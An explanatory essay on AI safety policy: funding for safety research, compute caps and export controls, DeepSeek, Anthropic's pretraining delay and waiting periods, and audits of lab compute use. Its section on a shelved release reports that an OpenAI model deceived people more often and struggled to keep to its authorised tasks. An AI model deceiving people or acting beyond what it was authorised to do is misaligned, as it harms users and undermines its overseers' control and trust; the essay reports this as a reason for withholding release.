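Funders can partly check in advance whether a safety problem would shrink anyway as models improve. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. More capable models did better on several of the tests, so those scores would have improved anyway as companies built stronger models. Other tests, including some of dishonest or harmful behaviour, did not follow this pattern. A grant for problems that don't go away with scale is more likely to change which technology arrives first.

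People also disagree about where safety researchers should work. In October 2026, Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* appealed to the staff of the leading labs. He wrote that he had once believed what he needed to in order to continue the work he loved. But researchers who leave lose access to the strongest models and any say over their release, and the people who replace them may care less about safety. Leaving therefore makes most sense for those whose work mainly improves the product, or who could do the same research elsewhere.

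### Spending on safety research

Nobody publishes a reliable total for safety research, so estimates of its size use different measures. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical research.

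Three recent commitments would total about $115 million a year if LawZero receives its full C$300 million and spends it over five years. The other two are from Nvidia and Safeguarded AI. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK*. Safeguarded AI has £59 million for about three and a half years.

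The $115 million is about 0.014% of the $828 billion in infrastructure spending discussed earlier, but most of that infrastructure isn't for research. It is 2.3% of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on compute for research and training in 2024. The second comparison is fairer because the kinds of spending are more similar, but it covers only one company's spending from two years earlier.

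The $115 million figure is also far from complete, because it leaves out foundations, government institutes and, above all, the labs' own safety teams, whose budgets are mostly secret. Some promised resources may also never arrive. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new safety team, but *Fortune* reported the following year that the team had never received anything close to that.

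Even with full accounts from every lab, the ratio of safety spending to other spending would depend on whether training on human feedback was counted as safety or as product development. A lab could report a large or tiny safety budget depending on whether it included this training.

Safety research's small share suggests that an extra researcher can bring safety work forward by more than they could bring forward AI in general, as in the earlier calculation for a neglected field. Compute may limit that gain, so Nvidia's promise of computing time could be useful even though it isn't cash. The small share doesn't by itself show that safety research needs more money, because safety research may not need as much as the rest of AI.

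## What limits on compute and releases change

Slowing other AI development can also give safety research more time. A government can restrict how much compute developers use or keep a model off the market, and a lab can hold back its own work. How much these measures slow progress depends on whether it comes mostly from ideas that people can find with a few chips or from experiments that need thousands.

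### How much compute an invention takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) counted the compute used to develop past inventions. Barnett, who is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. He listed 36 pretraining improvements that developers had described using in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and in their predecessors. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

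For each of the 36 improvements, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also worked out the team's hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second its chips could do. He then asked how many of the improvements would have been possible under two very strict caps. One limits total operations to what it took to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The other limits a team to eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, which together can do about 8,000 trillion operations a second.

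| Invention | Total FLOP | Capacity, in trillions of operations a second | Possible under the GPT-2 cap? | Possible with eight H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | Yes | Yes |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 | Yes | No |

Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the 36. A quarter of them took almost no computation, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and a researcher only has to check that the answers match. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could repeat all the original Transformer experiments in under four hours. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US chip export limits are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

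Barnett's count probably understates the compute that invention took. Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, so if a team used ten times as much compute on failed ones, the true total is 11 times the reported figure. Barnett also had no data on inventions that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and he left out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. But the count may overstate how much compute was needed, because researchers who had plenty of chips may have used more than necessary.

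He also usually counted only the first paper on an idea, which may not be where people learned its value. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so the benefit became clear only when models grew.

Counting inventions also gives each one equal weight. The Transformer fits easily under both caps, but training Chinchilla, which demonstrated the better split between model size and data, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 300 times the GPT-2 cap. Smaller experiments might have revealed the same rule, though perhaps not convincingly enough for other labs to follow it.

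The compute used to develop new inventions is also rising about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips are getting cheaper. If that continues, Barnett expects the median invention in 2028 to need about 10^24 FLOP, excluding those that need almost none. A cap that would have prevented half of the past inventions could therefore prevent many more of the future ones, unless researchers learned to use less compute.

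### What a cap does to the payoff

Some of Barnett's colleagues want governments to cap the size of training runs anyway. In their draft international agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. Forethought reports that the cap would be 10^24 FLOP and thinks it would work better than its designers expect.

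The designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a cap would soon become ineffective unless governments also restricted research. Forethought replies that, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of this fall came from inventions whose benefit grew with compute. Using an earlier version of their figures, it estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 given the actual growth in compute, but would have cut it by a factor of only 155 if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed at that level, the requirement would halve every 13 months instead of every seven.

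Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and the cap is 10^24. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, developers would reach the capability within the cap after about six years. If it halves every 13 months, they would take about 11 years.

Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM, but Patel and Han's experiments point to about the same rate of progress without that switch. If their separate gains from better data and recipes multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold in six years at constant compute, which is also a halving every 13 months. A cap would probably slow this kind of progress without ending it.

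Barnett and Forethought can both be right, because finding an idea and benefiting from it take different amounts of compute. The Transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, but by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, its advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Capping training runs at a thousandth of the compute they would otherwise use would make that advantage about seven times smaller. Under such a cap, researchers might still have invented the Transformer in 2017, but it would have mattered much less. If governments later lifted the cap, developers would get the missing benefit all at once, because the idea would still be available.

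The opposite policy is to let compute grow while slowing research on algorithms. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Forethought, the plan would slow algorithmic progress while training runs grew from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought doubts that anyone could hide the best ideas for long, because larger experiments make them easier to notice. The reward for breaking the rules would also grow. If a forbidden idea benefited from scale as the Transformer did, a millionfold increase in compute would make its advantage almost 50 times larger.

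### Chip export controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The ban is the closest thing to a real test of a compute cap. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with much slower connections to other chips, until the US government banned that too a year later. The rules have tightened and loosened several times since. The test is messy because Chinese companies bought chips before the bans took effect, smuggled some in and rented others abroad, and because nobody knows what they would have built with unlimited access.

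The design of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, largely explains why it took so little compute to train, though people often cite the model as proof that scarcity makes engineers inventive. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million hours of H800 time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours, 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100 to train the largest Llama 3.1. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, which is 11 times fewer than Llama uses. DeepSeek did not invent this design, and American labs with plenty of chips were using it too. The 2.8 million hours also exclude all of DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

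Other parts of the model show the influence of the export controls more clearly. According to their technical report, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. They also arranged the model so that each token needed weights from at most four servers. With faster connections, they would have had less reason to do either.

Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at large scale. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for V3, a small cluster by American standards but 256 times as many as Barnett's cap would allow. Josephson expects export controls to slow progress by making these large-scale techniques harder to discover and test, while smaller improvements continue.

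### How far behind Chinese labs are

Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It considered three ways in which a lab with a tenth of the compute could keep up:

- It could invent better methods, but labs with more compute can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.
- It could copy other labs' methods, but the richer labs can copy as well.
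- It could train on the answers of its rivals' models, a practice known as distillation, which Epoch AI thinks can cut the compute needed several-fold.

Epoch AI doubts that all three together would quite make up for a tenfold gap.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold gap in compute equals about 20 months of growth, while a lag of 6–12 months equals a gap of only two to four times. Chinese labs would therefore be making up the remaining factor of about 2.5 to five in other ways, which fits Epoch AI's view of distillation.

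But the compute gap between labs may be smaller. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. A gap of 3.5 times corresponds to about 11 months of growth, so it could account for the whole lag without distillation playing a part. On either estimate, the shortage seems to have set Chinese labs back by months rather than many years.

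Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI had not changed much, but expected new American data centres to widen it. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be growing.

Compute scarcity has had less effect on the direction of Chinese research. DeepSeek and Moonshot still pretrain large networks on text and then use reinforcement learning, as American labs do. Scarcity mostly changed their engineering, which now focuses more on memory, communication and the cost of running a model. American labs want those savings too, so scarcity probably led Chinese labs to do more of what every lab was already doing.

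A shortage of compute also doesn't explain why so many Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Meta published its weights when it had far more compute, and according to Epoch AI, Baidu switched from closed to open models partly because of DeepSeek's success.

The controls could still have a larger effect on direction through hardware, because they give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. If those chips are good at different operations from Nvidia's, Chinese researchers will have reason to choose different methods, just as researchers elsewhere chose methods that suited GPUs. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to close much of the compute gap within two or three years but is much less certain about later years.

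### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

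Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The day after the announcement, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the training run that starts in January will use better methods than one started in November would have. Anthropic loses mostly the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. In an example with invented numbers, if that model would make research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late sets research back by about two and a half days (42 × 0.06).

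The forecast also depends on the model's assumptions about AI research. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) explains that the model assumes compute grows by about 180% a year whatever happens, and that AI systems quickly become better at judging which research to pursue. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI systems improve much more slowly at judging whether a result is valuable in practice. In that version, AI that can beat top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. If researchers often need a full-sized model to find out whether an idea works, delaying pretraining would also set progress back by more than two or three days.

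Anthropic made a second commitment that may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far such waiting periods would push back two milestones if developers kept to them throughout a period of rapid progress:

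| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait delays the second milestone by more than 14 days because it applies again to each new model, and each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They think longer waits would still fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower progress might provide, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that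 the inadequacy of the 14-day offer nearly leaves him speechless.

These estimates cover only the direct effect. Amodei also hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies copy good practices because job candidates, and sometimes customers, prefer a responsible lab. He says he has often seen rivals become more interested in a practice after a few candidates cited it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. If several labs adopted the 14-day wait because Anthropic had, the wait would have much more influence than the six-week delay. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and no one outside it has measured the effect.

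### A shelved release and a withdrawal order

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI's decision therefore changed which model customers got and delayed their upgrade by about a month.

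Parrack uses cases like this to argue that slowing down may set a lab back less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lab that took more care earlier might have avoided some of those interruptions and made about as much progress.

The US government has acted more forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, says the withdrawal lasted 20 days. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's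 executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The order showed that a government can take a leading model away from its users almost immediately, which no competitor or voluntary agreement could have done. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use other companies' models in the meantime.

Limits on release mainly affect who uses a model and for what. By themselves, they don't stop a lab from using an unreleased model in its own research, and much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such use. They could even speed up research if the lab gave its researchers the chips that would have served customers. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release.

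### What a coordinated limit would need

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of slowing AI development. They said that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the necessary technical and governance tools do not exist yet. In September, Amodei published his first call for a slowdown. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it within a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already publicly opposed the idea.

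Such support can become a limit only if companies can check that their rivals are keeping to it. Outsiders can't even check Anthropic's delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips depends on such verified reports. A lab with unmonitored chips can easily break even a rule about when it may use a new model.

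Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose adding to these reports a cap on the share of compute a lab uses for capabilities research. In their example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. The cap would limit capabilities research to 15% from January 2027, and the lab could use the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up very rapidly.

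A cap on the percentage of a lab's compute that goes to capabilities research doesn't stop research compute from growing. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the lab's total compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as the AI Futures Project assumes, its research compute will return to the original level after about 17 months. To keep slowing research after that, governments would have to lower the percentage. Larsen and Dean see the extra year mainly as time to negotiate something more durable.

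*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one version of a waiting period. A developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights and can then use the model only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would initially be ten days and might rise to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as using a corrected model against a faulty one that was already causing harm. annawang would let the developer continue training during the wait, partly because stopping training allows unused improvements in algorithms to pile up.

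elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period keeps interrupting the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

### Cheating and small experiments

A lab that wanted to cheat could label capabilities research as safety research, or run it on undeclared chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) accept on the website for their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that their basic auditing method could not withstand serious attempts at evasion. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means a lab could secretly use 6% of its compute for capabilities, a 15% cap would in effect be 21%, which allows 40% more capabilities research than intended.

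Some work, such as training on human feedback, would be hard to classify even for an honest company.

Barnett's results show that auditors can realistically monitor a few companies with hundreds of thousands of chips each, but not everyone who has eight chips. A coordinated limit could therefore stop people from using new ideas at the largest scale much more easily than it could stop them from having those ideas. The rules would need revising as the ideas accumulated.

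### The benefits people would lose

Slower development also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, where he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI would lead to cures for major diseases, a year's delay would mean that some people die whom those cures would have saved.

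Larsen and Dean's cap would reduce this loss, because customers would get more of the existing compute. In their example, customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. People would have more access to current models but would wait longer for better ones. That would benefit a company that wants cheaper software, but not a patient who needs a drug that only a future model could discover.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to examine whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time but delays better services for everyone, while taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In the main version of the model, a lab that takes extra safety compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe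 from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the baseline risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research improved on these results by at most one percentage point.

If that is right, slowing capabilities research is less important than its supporters think. But Gan had to assume how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows. If safety researchers mostly need time to understand new problems, giving them chips now used to serve customers would help much less.

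### Rivals who do not join

A limit in the United States would not apply to Chinese labs. If American labs were nine months ahead and slowed to half their normal speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the lead would disappear in 18 months. But Chinese labs make some of their progress by learning from American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic limit would also slow Chinese labs by leaving them with weaker American models to distil or steal. If Chinese labs slowed to three-quarters of their normal speed as a result, the lead would last three years.

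Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks the main American advantage is compute rather than a few months of research. With nine times China's compute, the United States could match the amount China uses for AI research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This advantage is less useful if China pools its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. It would also shrink if export controls failed, so on this argument a country that wants to slow its own labs safely has more reason to restrict its rivals' chips.

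Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to respond to the AI race. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would last, so the United States would have to reach an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.
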